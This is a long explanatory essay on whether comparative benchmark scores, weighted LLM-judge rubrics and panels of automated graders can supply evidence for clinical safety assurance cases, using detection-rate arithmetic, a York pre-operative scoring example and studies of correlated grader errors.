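# Whether comparative benchmark scores can support safety assurance cases for language model outputs

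## What comparative scores say and what an assurance case must show

A language model is a program that writes text in answer to text, and people mostly judge its writing by comparison. They compare an output with an expert's answer or with another program's output for the same question, or they rank whole systems by their results on a shared test, called a benchmark. The resulting comparative score places an output or a system relative to something else. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry has relied on such cases since the 1960s. A hospital that wants a language model to answer patients' questions can easily find comparative scores for it, but the hospital needs something closer to an assurance case, and it is not obvious how much of one the scores can supply.

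Comparative scores exist because experts cannot review every output. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) calls expert review the reference standard for clinical text, but says it does not scale to the volume of output that developers produce while building and testing a model. According to the review *Artificial Authority*, a language model in the study *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* assessed each summary of a patient's records in 22 seconds, while physicians took about ten minutes. Expert review is also expensive. One round of the checks in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) covers 650 questions with six candidate answers each, or 15 pairs per question, and human experts would need about $82,000 and 100 days to repeat it.

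So developers use an automated grader to read the outputs and decide whether each one is acceptable or which of two is better. The grader is usually a language model itself, and researchers call it an "LLM judge" (LLM stands for large language model).

### Three kinds of comparison

One kind of comparative score measures an output against a reference answer. BLEU, for example, was developed to compare machine translations with human ones. It is now used well beyond translation, and *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes researchers who applied it to safety arguments drafted by language models. An automated grader can also rate an output against a reference answer, with more flexibility than a formula allows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this method as most useful for factual questions on which the grader's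 own knowledge may be unreliable. Both methods require an existing reference answer. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports no reference-based results for one of its datasets because no appropriate reference answers existed.

Comparing one output with another requires no reference. Pakull and colleagues give the example of a grader who has to pick the better organised of two discharge summaries for the same hospital patient. Some comparisons produce a concordance score, which measures how far two outputs for the same case agree. Clegg and colleagues build one to compare an AI anaesthetist's pre-operative risk brief with the briefs of AI specialists.

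Comparisons between systems usually combine many smaller judgements. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) cites the example of Chatbot Arena, which compares language models using large numbers of human preferences between pairs of answers. MedHELM, a medical benchmark, ranks models across clinical tasks with scores from automated graders. Pakull and colleagues note that hospital committees may well consult such rankings when choosing a model.

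None of these scores has a fixed reference point, so the top-ranked system may still be poor. Two discharge summaries can omit the same drug allergy, and the comparison will still rank one above the other.

Graders can also judge a single output. A pointwise grader gives it a mark, say from 1 to 10, and a pass-or-fail grader reports whether it contains a defined violation, which is much nearer to what a safety argument needs. Pakull and colleagues audited six language models as graders of German clinical texts and found that graders which came close to the experts' level in one format did not do so in the others. Some of the difference may come from the texts, since each format had its own set, but a hospital still has no grounds for assuming that a grader with a good record in comparisons is also good at spotting violations.

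### The parts of an assurance case

The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines an assurance case as a "reasoned and compelling argument" that a system will do what it is meant to do when people use it for a specified purpose in a specified setting. Evidence has to back the argument up. Engineers call an assurance case about safety a safety case.

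*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the components of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of some object. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a set of test results. The argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim and gives the reason the evidence should persuade anyone that the claim is true.

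*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model at the Mayo Clinic that answers patients' questions before and after surgery. The top claim in an assurance case for an assistant like this might be that it is acceptably safe for the hospital's surgical patients when they ask about fasting, medicines and recovery. The argument might then address each hazard in turn, and the claim would stand if the risk from each hazard and the combined risk were low enough. Test results and clinicians' reviews of real conversations could serve as evidence.

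A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a reply that tells a patient with a warning sign of an emergency to wait and see. Severity is how bad the resulting harm would be. Both depend on the context of use, including who asks, about what, and who else could catch a mistake. Clegg and colleagues point out that errors of the same type can differ in severity, and that where an error occurs may be as critical as its type.

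An acceptance criterion is the highest level of risk at which the hospital may use the system. For example, the hospital might allow at most one missed emergency per 100,000 conversations. It must set this limit before the team sees its results, since a limit chosen afterward is not an acceptance criterion. A 60% win rate over a rival assistant can't show whether the system meets the limit, because it measures how often the system's answers were preferred, not how often it missed an emergency.

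According to SCSC, claims hold only in a specified context, and a well-made case also lists its assumptions, which are statements it deliberately leaves unsubstantiated. The standard's example is an argument that a system is safe because its designers have eliminated all hazards, on the assumption that they have identified every credible one. That is a strong assumption for a language model because, as Lee and colleagues stress, developers discover what such a model can do after training it, whereas designers of a classical system specify its behaviour in advance.

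Some assurance cases record their own weak points too. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a case for a coding agent, a model that writes software with some independence. The case includes "warrants", which state what each step of reasoning depends on, and "defeaters", which record what could undo a claim. Its top claim is that an argument for safe deployment will be possible once the planned controls exist and the evidence meets its objectives, not that the agent is safe to deploy now.

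Engineers draw assurance cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) or Claims–Arguments–Evidence (CAE), and the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) provides a common model for both. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) says that putting an argument into GSN does not make it true.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the Windscale nuclear fire of 1957, after which the British nuclear industry adopted them in 1965. The offshore oil and rail industries followed after their own disasters. Regulators were meant to set goals and let operators, who know their plant best, show how they meet them. But the review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006 highlighted how safety cases can become mere paperwork. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but concede that industries adopt them on face validity,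 without conclusive evidence that they work.

### Safe model, safe task

People call a language model safe in general, or call its outputs safe for one particular job, and evidence for one claim does not automatically support the other. Much recent work on safety cases for the most capable models concerns the general claim. It examines, as Habli and colleagues put it, whether the model poses a dangerous threat to society and whether anyone can control it, without focusing on a particular deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, is an example. The company wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

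Clegg and colleagues ask whether a model can be trusted to do a given task safely, given the task's context and requirements, rather than how well it resists jailbreaks (attempts to talk it out of its safeguards). A model that refuses every request for help with a weapon can still give a patient the wrong fasting time. From this they conclude that generic performance benchmarks "carry no weight" in most safety-critical contexts. That seems right for the top claim of an assurance case, since a general score doesn't show where in the hospital's work the errors would occur. It is perhaps too harsh for more modest uses, such as ruling out a clearly unsuitable model before anyone spends money on testing it.

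English health care already divides the work along similar lines. DCB0129 covers manufacturers of health IT systems and DCB0160 covers the organisations that deploy them, so a hospital has its own clinical risks to manage however good the manufacturer's documents are. Both standards predate the present technology, and NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* lists artificial intelligence among the technologies whose risks they do not adequately address. For now, health and care bodies must "have regard to" the standards, which is a weaker duty than compliance, but future revisions are likely to draw on stronger legal powers.

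### The four possible results of a grader

For a given task, definition of "unsafe" and population of inputs, the quantity of interest is the violation rate, which is the true share of outputs that are unsafe. An automated grader measures this rate only indirectly, because it can correctly pass safe outputs and flag unsafe ones, but it can also wrongly pass unsafe outputs and flag safe ones. The table shows these four outcomes, with counts from the Mayo Clinic study in brackets. Physicians in that study sorted replies into correct and incorrect, which can stand in for safe and unsafe for now.

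| | Output truly unsafe | Output truly safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader flags it** | Caught (322) | False alarm (50) |
| **Grader passes it** | Missed (35) | Rightly passed (878) |
| **Total** | 357 | 928 |

Two rates summarise the table, and each stays within one column:

detection rate = caught ÷ all truly unsafe = 322 ÷ 357 = 90.2%

false-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ all truly safe = 50 ÷ 928 = 5.4%

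The counts come from 1,285 exchanges between 112 patients and the assistant. Two physicians classified each exchange independently and settled their disagreements by discussion, with a third physician where necessary, so "truly" in the table means "in the physicians' agreed opinion". The grader then classified the same exchanges by the same rules. Collaco and colleagues treat a correct reply as the positive result, so their "sensitivity" of 94.6% is the share of good replies that the grader passed, and their "specificity" is the detection rate.

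The grader's reported overall accuracy of 93.4% is a poor guide to safety. A grader that passed every reply without reading it would have scored 72.2% on the same exchanges, with a detection rate of zero.

"Incorrect" also cannot stand in for "unsafe". The study counted a reply as incorrect if it failed to send a patient with an emergency to get help, but also if it sent a patient to the emergency services for no reason. These errors differ greatly in severity. The 35 misses could all be slightly incomplete answers, or several could be missed emergencies, and the detection rate would be 90.2% either way. Collaco and colleagues reviewed individual disagreements only for the 50 false alarms, where the grader had mostly been stricter than the physicians about how specific or complete an answer had to be. They did not do the same for the misses, which matter more for a safety argument.

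Pakull and colleagues come closer to measuring harm. In one part of their audit, graders searched letters to cancer patients for errors. They detected between 13% and 90% of the clinically harmful ones, depending on the model and its instructions. Even the best combination missed about 10% of the errors that clinicians had marked as major or critical, and given the sample size, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%. It also raised many false alarms. A grader that flags more readily catches more errors but also raises more false alarms, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate.

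### From one comparison to "acceptably safe"

Suppose a hospital puts 1,000 patients' questions to two assistants, A and B, and an automated grader prefers A's reply on 600 of them. To get from any one of those verdicts to the claim that A is acceptably safe for the hospital's surgical patients, the hospital has to accept all of the following:

1. The grader's verdict on that question was right.
2. Verdicts on many questions, and on several qualities of each reply, combine into a score in which a grave error stays visible.
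3. Where several graders agreed, they agreed because the reply was good, and not because they all have the same blind spot.
4. The result survives correction for the grader's misses and false alarms.
5. The score tracks harm to patients, as opposed to fluency, length or some other quality that graders happen to like.
6. Being better than B is good enough, either because B already met the acceptance criterion or because someone has measured A against that criterion directly.
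7. The questions resemble those that patients will ask, and there were enough of them to bring rare and serious failures to light.
8. Other evidence deals with the hazards that no score touches.

In a GSN diagram, each of these would be a goal with its own supporting evidence. If one of them fails, A may still be safe, but we can no longer conclude that from the 600 wins.

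## Combining several comparisons into one weighted score

Graders often score the completeness, precision and organization of a clinical text separately, because a text can do well on one and poorly on another. Developers usually combine these sub-scores into one number, giving more weight to the qualities they consider more important. A hospital that wants to use this number in a safety argument needs to know whether a serious error would still show up in it.

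### The York pre-operative study

Clegg and colleagues, from the University of York and Bradford Royal Infirmary, built an example of such a score. Before an operation under general anaesthetic, a hospital clinic reads the patient's record and writes a brief on the risks. In the example, language models take over the clinical roles. Each of these "agents" has its own instructions, and they work in four steps:

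1. A surgeon agent suggests an operation that suits the patient.
2. An anaesthetist agent reads the record, writes a risk brief and chooses which specialists to consult.
3. Each specialist agent, such as a cardiologist or a kidney specialist, writes a brief on the risks in its own field and copies out the passages of the record that support it.
4. An adjudicator agent, which is the automated grader, compares the anaesthetist's brief with each specialist's brief and gives each pair a concordance score from 0 to 100.

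A human anaesthetist would then see one score per specialist on a dashboard, in green, amber or red. The study uses an imaginary scenario to illustrate the design of such a score, but provides no evidence of its accuracy. Clegg and colleagues give no statistics on how often the anaesthetist agent made errors or how often the adjudicator caught them, because the results would depend on the model.

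The adjudicator gives each pair of briefs five sub-scores between 0 and 1:

| Measure | Weight | What the adjudicator looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 30% | The share of the specialist's risks that the anaesthetist's brief also contains |
| Critical items | 30% | Breaches of the specialist's safety rules |
| Correctness and specificity | 20% | Contradictions and vague statements |
| Prioritisation | 10% | Whether both briefs put the top risks in the same order |
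| Actionability | 10% | Whether both briefs agree on monitoring, preparation and reasons to delay surgery |

The safety rules are called quality gates. For example, one of the kidney specialist's gates is to delay surgery and treat the patient first if the potassium level is 6.0 or higher. If the evidence triggers a gate and the anaesthetist's brief doesn't mention it, the critical-items sub-score can be at most 0.4, or 0.2 after several major misses. A major miss also caps the overall score at 69 and sends the case to a human reviewer. The grades are "High" from 90, "Medium" from 70 to 89, "Low" from 40 to 69 and "Very Low" below 40.

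### What the score does with a missed risk

Suppose the kidney specialist lists ten risks and the anaesthetist's brief contains nine of them. The missing one is a dangerously high potassium level. Coverage is 0.9 and critical items is 0.4. Suppose also, generously, that the other three sub-scores are perfect:

100 × (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.4 + 0.20 × 1 + 0.10 × 1 + 0.10 × 1) = 79

The brief omits a reason to postpone the operation, but the weighted sum still rates it "Medium". Only the overall cap lowers the total to 69, or "Low", and alerts a human. The cap on the sub-score keeps the brief out of the "High" band, since the best possible total with one major miss is 82, but it can't guarantee a "Low" rating. Even a critical-items score of zero leaves a total of 70, which is still "Medium", if everything else is perfect.

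The capped number can still mislead anyone who sorts patients by score. A mediocre brief that breaches no gate might get 0.6 for correctness and 0.5 for coverage, prioritisation and actionability. Its total would be 67, two points below the brief that missed the potassium. The hospital would therefore have to show the warning next to the score.

A cap also can't help if nobody notices the risk. Clegg and colleagues use the example of bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug that can leave a patient's lungs sensitive to high levels of oxygen for years. Anaesthetists routinely give patients much more oxygen than room air contains. Suppose the anaesthetist agent and the respiratory specialist agent both overlook an old course of bleomycin in the record. The anaesthetist's brief contains every risk on the specialist's list, so coverage is perfect. No gate is triggered either, because the adjudicator works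 from the two briefs and the passages the agents copied out, and none of them mention the drug. The score can be 100 while the patient is still at risk. Agents that run on similar language models may well miss the same risks.

Doctors disagree about how large this risk is. *Review of cancer therapies for the perioperative physician* gives the usual advice to keep oxygen at or below 30% during the operation, but notes that the data conflict. *Anticancer Chemotherapy and it's Anaesthetic Implications (Current Concepts)* traces the advice to a report of five patients who died after receiving more than 39% oxygen. In a later series, 77 patients had 97 major operations with more than 40% oxygen and none died. The researchers considered careful fluid management more important than restricting oxygen. An anaesthetist who doesn't know about the bleomycin can't take either precaution, so the omission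 matters whichever side is right.

### How a good score offsets a dangerous one

A weighted sum lets a gain in one quality offset a loss in another. In the York example, critical items count three times as much as prioritisation, so a gain of 0.3 on prioritisation offsets a loss of 0.1 on critical items. But listing the other risks in a better order does not protect a patient whose potassium level should have stopped the operation.

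Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves that a weighted average can rank one system above another even if it does worse on the critical measure. The algebra is short. Let *w* be the weight of the critical sub-score, and suppose one brief is worse than another by *d* on that sub-score. It still gets the higher total if its weighted average on everything else is better by more than

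*wd* ÷ (1 − *w*)

With the York weight of 0.3 on critical items, a brief that scores 0.4 on those items beats one that scores 1.0 if it leads by more than 0.26 on the rest. A larger weight makes such reversals rarer, but no weight below 1 rules them out.

Multiplying the sub-scores instead of adding them helps somewhat. A weighted geometric mean raises each sub-score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, so very low sub-scores lower the total more. The brief that missed the potassium would get 74 instead of 79, which is still "Medium". A zero would bring the whole score to zero, but Lonkar's version adds a small constant to each sub-score, and the result depends heavily on that constant. If the sub-score for critical items is zero and the others are perfect, the total is 25 with a constant of 0.01 and 49 with a constant of 0.1. Lonkar recommends reporting both kinds of average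 only as secondary summaries.

### Caps, gates and the worst sub-score

Hospitals already use a summed score in which one very abnormal result can override the total. The National Early Warning Score gives patients points for abnormal vital signs and adds them up. In the Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017), a total of 0 to 4 normally means low risk, but 3 points for any single sign require an urgent response from ward staff. A patient with one very abnormal reading therefore gets a faster response than a patient with three slightly abnormal ones, although both have 3 points.

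Some benchmarks for language models have similar rules. In *GAPS* (2025), which tests models on clinical questions, a single critical error sets the score for an answer to zero. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) records critical failures separately so that they don't disappear in the average. But its medical-safety measure covers only harmful statements, and other measures cover omissions.

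Lonkar applies the override to whole systems. Before anyone compares averages, a system has to pass a gate for each type of critical error. Its rate of that error must be below a limit the organisation fixed in advance, even after allowing for the uncertainty of a small sample. A system with too many sign errors in financial amounts would fail, even if its average were better than that of a system that passed. This is much closer to an acceptance criterion than a weighted score is, because good performance elsewhere can't make up for failing a gate.

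A simpler alternative is to report only the worst sub-score. The table compares the rules on three briefs: the one that omits the high potassium level, one that is perfect except for a prioritisation score of 0.3, and one that, like the specialist's brief, omits bleomycin.

| Rule | High potassium omitted | Risks in a poor order | Bleomycin omitted from both briefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 79 | 93 | 100 |
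| Weighted sum with the York cap | 69 | 93 | 100 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 74 | 89 | 100 |
| Worst sub-score | 40 | 30 | 100 |

Using the worst sub-score as the overall score stops good results from hiding bad ones, but it treats flaws in every quality as equally dangerous. It rates a badly ordered list below a list that omits a reason to delay surgery. This rule makes more sense when every sub-score measures a serious hazard. None of the four rules fixes the bleomycin problem, because they all start from sub-scores that are already wrong.

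The same limit applies whenever a grader misses an error that appears in only one of the two briefs. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, Reynolds (2026) judged task success, policy compliance and risk separately. An automated grader then assessed 54 outputs. It agreed with Reynolds's labels up to 98.1% of the time, depending on the type of label, but it never gave the same risk label to the outputs that Reynolds had marked as risky. The test used only 18 different items and one person's provisional labels, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is, but it does show that keeping scores separate offers no protection if the grader fails on the score that matters.

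### Averages over many cases and measures of the tail

Averaging over many cases greatly weakens even a strict override. Suppose assistant A scores 95 on 990 of 1,000 cases and makes a critical error on each of the other ten, so the override sets those scores to zero. Its average is still 94.05, which ranks it above an assistant B that scores 93 on every case and makes no critical errors. For a safety argument, the rate of overrides is more useful than the average. *MoveBench* (2026), a benchmark for sports and health coaching that also lets safety votes override a weighted score, advises researchers to report that rate separately.

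Another approach is to look at the worst results, which statisticians call the tail of the distribution. An early example for language models was the "metrics portfolio", a 2023 idea borrowed from finance. In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) converted each measure into a percentile among the outputs of all the models being compared. They then combined each output's percentiles into a weighted geometric mean and compared the models' averages over their worst outputs, using every possible cutoff for "worst", from a tiny fraction of the outputs to all of them.

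A test of this portfolio method compared 12 models using eight automatic measures and 5,000 instructions. Flan-T5 came close to last on the tail comparison but sixth by mean win rate, which counts how often a model beats the others and ignores how badly it loses. But the portfolio is still purely comparative, so adding a few very poor models to the pool raises the percentiles of all the others without making their outputs any safer.

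*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) applies a tail measure to social harm. The study tested 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts, and three automated graders rated each response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. The method weights the combined rating towards the most severe grader's score. If one grader gives the maximum harm score of 1 and the other two give 0, the combined rating for that type of harm is about 0.78, compared with a plain average of 0.33.

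SHARP then combines the four harm ratings, *b*, *f*, *e* and *k*, into one harm score for the response:

*H* = 1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)(1 − *e*)(1 − *k*)

A response with 0.5 for bias and zero for everything else gets 0.5, whereas a plain average would give 0.125. Because many bad responses score close to 1, Abhishek and colleagues convert the score to a logarithmic scale, −ln(1 − *H*), which spreads them out. Scores of 0.99 and 0.999 become 4.6 and 6.9. The main result for each model is its average on this scale over the worst 5% of prompts (about 45 of the 901), a measure known in finance as the conditional value at risk.

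Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better than Gemini 1.5 Pro on the ordinary average (0.449 against 0.463, where lower is better) but worse on the average of the worst 5% (3.782 against 3.499). This is the only pair of the 11 models that changes places, and Abhishek and colleagues caution that neighbouring models can be too close to separate statistically, so on this evidence a tail measure changes little about a ranking.

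The tail score may be more useful as a limit. Abhishek and colleagues suggest excluding any model whose tail score exceeds a chosen tolerance, whatever its average. A hospital would find that tolerance hard to choose, since the scores are not probabilities of real harm and a model can also get a low harm score by refusing to answer. A tail measure would not find the bleomycin case either, because its score of 100 would put it among the best results.

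### The judgement about harm in the weights

Whoever chooses the weights makes a judgement about harm, even if they think of it as a technical setting. Weighting coverage and critical items at 30% each treats the same loss on either as equally bad. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026), which scores business assistants that look up documents, says its eight weights reflect "organizational risk tolerance". Hallucination (invented content) has a weight of 20%, and getting identifiers right has 10%. But those percentages don't specify how many invented answers a company is prepared to accept, or what those answers might cost.

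One reasonable objection is that weights hardly matter in practice. Trying other weights for the business score typically changed the totals by less than 3%. In the health check-up study, the main grader's scores for two systems differed by 0.103 points out of 2 with the chosen weights and by 0.109 with equal weights. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) compared several ways of weighting the same criteria, found no consistent improvement, and concluded that the design of the criteria matters more.

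These results concern totals over many answers, and sub-scores often rise and fall together. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, found correlations above 0.93 between most of the criteria that their graders were supposed to assess separately. If the sub-scores are nearly the same, almost any weights will produce the same total. But a safety argument has to deal with the rare answer that is good in every respect but one, and the total for such an answer depends heavily on the weights. The brief that missed the potassium gets 86 before the cap if all five measures count equally, 79 with the York weights, and 62 if critical items count for 60% and the other weights shrink in proportion.

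A criterion's influence on the total score may also differ from its assigned weight. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that graders can separate good from bad answers by a wide margin on one criterion and a narrow margin on another, so criteria with equal weights affect the total unequally. For example, if the York adjudicator never gave less than 0.8 for correctness, that measure could change the total by at most 4 points, despite its weight of 20%.

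### Doubts about the sub-scores and conditions for trusting them

Clegg and colleagues are sceptical of their own score, partly because some of its terms have no fixed meaning. The instructions tell the adjudicator to "penalise" inaccuracies but not by how much, or whether the penalty should depend on the danger to the patient. They also don't define "factually supported". In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models judge whether answers were accurate. More detailed instructions reduced the graders' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, although overall accuracy rarely changed much. Reversing the numbers attached to the same descriptions on a scale also affected every grader tested to some extent, according to *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026).

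A well-defined measure can also be the wrong one. For example, if the record gives an oxygen saturation of 88% and the anaesthetist's brief says only "low oxygen", the adjudicator lowers the specificity score. Clegg and colleagues point out that an anaesthetist knows what low oxygen means for the operation, so the exact figure would not make the patient safer. The lower score might only cause an unnecessary review.

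It is also uncertain how the adjudicator calculates coverage. When Clegg and colleagues asked the model, it said that it divided the number of matched specialist items by the total number of specialist items, but the instructions it had written for the adjudicator did not contain this formula. The study also calls the measure a Jaccard index, which instead divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct items across both lists. If the specialist lists ten risks, the anaesthetist lists twelve and eight match, the model's formula gives 0.8 and the Jaccard index is 0.57. Unless a program does the calculation, nobody can be sure which of these the adjudicator produces, if either.

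Asking a language model for an overall verdict makes this worse. Feuer and colleagues had four models compare answers on five criteria and then give an overall judgement. Depending on the model and settings, the criterion scores left between 26% and 90% of the variation in the overall judgements unexplained. The models could weigh the criteria as they chose, and stronger models have since replaced them, so a current model given a fixed formula may do much better. Calculating the weighted score with a few lines of ordinary code would avoid the problem.

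However, code can't decide whether two phrases mean the same thing. In the York example, the anaesthetist agent rewrote "arterial oxygen saturation" as "SpO₂". If the adjudicator doesn't recognise such synonyms, it will wrongly count a risk as missing. Developers can make the agents use a common vocabulary, but they can't impose one on years of existing patient records. A list of synonyms would help only if tests on the full range of possible inputs showed that the model used it.

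Clegg and colleagues would trust such a score only under demanding conditions. The instructions must define each measure as an explicit quantity, and a conventional program must do the calculations in a way that others can check. Reviewers must be able to trace each judgement to its evidence, which was harder than expected in the example because the copied passages were hard to match to the briefs. The weights need a written rationale that reflects the greatest risks to the patient, and an argument that a high or low score on one measure can't undermine the safety of the overall judgement. Measures that depend on a model's interpretation need particular scrutiny, even if they give consistent results.

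A hospital that met these conditions could explain and reproduce its score. It would still need someone to check the original record for risks that both agents had missed.

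## Whether more graders reduce the risk of a wrong judgement

A hospital that does not trust one automated grader can use several and accept the majority judgement. The French mathematician Condorcet argued in 1785 that if every voter is right more often than wrong and votes independently, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, approaching certainty. Researchers who apply this classic argument to language models call the group of graders a panel or a jury. The assumption of independence is its weak point here, because language models learn from much the same text and may make the same mistakes.

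### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose three graders each give the wrong verdict on 10% of outputs, and knowing where one errs tells us nothing about where the others do. The majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The panel therefore errs on 2.8% of outputs, and all three graders err together on only 0.1%.

Now suppose the three graders share a blind spot and are all wrong on the same 5% of outputs, perhaps those that leave out a dangerous fact. Each grader still errs on 10% of outputs overall, so each errs on about 5.3% of the rest. If those remaining errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 5.8% of all outputs, and all three are wrong together on about 5%.

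| Panel | Majority wrong | All graders wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One grader | 10% | 10% |
| Three, independent | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Three, shared blind spot | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| Nine, independent | 0.09% | Almost never |
| Nine, shared blind spot | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The vote still lowers the error rate from 10% to 5.8%. But going from three graders to nine removes only errors outside the blind spot, and the rate will stay at or above 5% however many graders with the same blind spot are added. The blind spot also makes unanimous verdicts much less reliable. If the verdict is simply "safe" or "unsafe", about one unanimous verdict in 730 is wrong when errors are independent, compared with one in 17 with the blind spot. Testing the graders one at a time would not reveal this, because each errs on 10% of outputs with or without the blind spot.

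### The effective number of graders

To find out how far two graders err together, a tester needs a set of outputs with known correct verdicts. The tester writes 1 wherever a grader is wrong and 0 wherever it is right, then calculates the correlation between the two graders' columns. Statisticians call this correlation φ (phi). If both graders err at the same rate *p*, and both are wrong on a share *c* of the outputs, then

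φ = (*c* − *p*²) ÷ (*p*(1 − *p*))

φ is 0 if they err together only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they always err on the same outputs. With the blind spot, any two of the graders are both wrong on 5.26% of outputs, which gives a φ of 0.47.

For a panel of *k* graders, with φ now averaged over all pairs, the effective number of graders is

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

This formula comes from survey statistics. The share of wrong votes in a panel varies from one output to the next. If the graders are independent, the variance of that share is *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *k*, which shrinks as the panel grows. Correlation between graders multiplies the variance by 1 + (*k* − 1)φ, as *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as graders, points out. The effective number of graders is the size of an independent panel with the same variance.

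Our three graders with a blind spot are equivalent to about 1.5 independent graders, and nine of them would be equivalent to about 1.9. However many we add, the equivalent number of independent graders can't exceed 1 ÷ φ, or about 2.1.

The effective number measures how much information the votes contain, and it does not translate directly into an error rate. For example, two independent graders cannot form a majority when they disagree. The number is also an average over all the outputs in the test. Graders on a panel could make fairly independent errors on routine replies but all miss the same emergencies, and the average would not show this.

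### Programs that fail together

Long before language models existed, engineers tried a similar remedy for faulty software, called N-version programming. Several teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run at once, and a voter takes the majority result. The idea came from hardware, where duplicate parts wear out independently. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) caution in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* that software does not automatically gain the same benefit, because its faults are design faults.

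In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether 27 independently written versions of one program failed independently. Each version went through a million tests, according to Ganssle, an engineer who writes about embedded systems. The individual versions were extremely reliable, but more than one failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict. Knight and Leveson concluded that engineers should use multiversion programming with care and allow for dependent errors when estimating reliability.

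Why would programmers who never met make the same mistakes? Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee offered an explanation in 1985. Some inputs are harder than others, so let θ be the probability that a newly written program fails on a given input. Two programs by separate teams both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

If failures were independent, the probability of two programs failing together would be the first term alone. The variance is above zero whenever difficulty varies, so even programs written in isolation will fail together more often than that. The same formula applies to the graders in the blind-spot example, where θ is 1 on 5% of the outputs and 0.053 on the others. The first term is then 1% and the variance is about 4.3%, so two graders err together on about 5.3% of outputs.

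Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs that teams develop by different methods. Each method has its own θ, and the covariance between the two replaces the variance. This covariance can be negative if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, in which case the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would. This gives a hospital a reason to pair a language model with something that works quite differently, such as a conventional program that reads the potassium level from the patient's record, before paying for a second language model.

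*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the 1986 experiment with programs written by AI, using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. On average, groups of three versions that voted were more reliable than single programs. This is compatible with the 1986 finding that failures were correlated, since voting can help even then.

An assurance case would still need evidence of how strongly the failures are correlated, and that evidence may be impossible to get for very rare failures. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required reliability is extremely high. They also find the subjective arguments for independence too weak to justify treating it as an axiom.

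### Nine language models as a panel

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation for language models. Its nine graders came from seven model families: two each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. In the main test, MNLI, the graders read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct.

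Each of the nine graders was wrong on 28% to 36% of the 1,000 items. The average correlation (φ) between their errors was 0.39, so the effective number of independent graders was 2.18 (95% confidence interval 2.07 to 2.31). Kohli found similar numbers on two other language-reasoning sets, SNLI and AlphaNLI, and on RewardBench, where graders choose the better of two answers.

| Test | Effective number | Panel accuracy | Best single grader | Panel accuracy if errors were independent |
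|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The last column comes from a simulation in which each grader kept its own pattern of errors but voted independently of the others. The simulation also allowed for differences in item difficulty, measured by how much the human labels varied. Shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap on MNLI, or 13.5% with a finer division of the items. This suggests that the items language models tend to get wrong are often not the ones people find hard, so a hospital can't identify the cases a panel is likely to misjudge just by asking clinicians which ones are difficult.

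On MNLI, all nine graders gave the same answer for 319 items, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. If the graders' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

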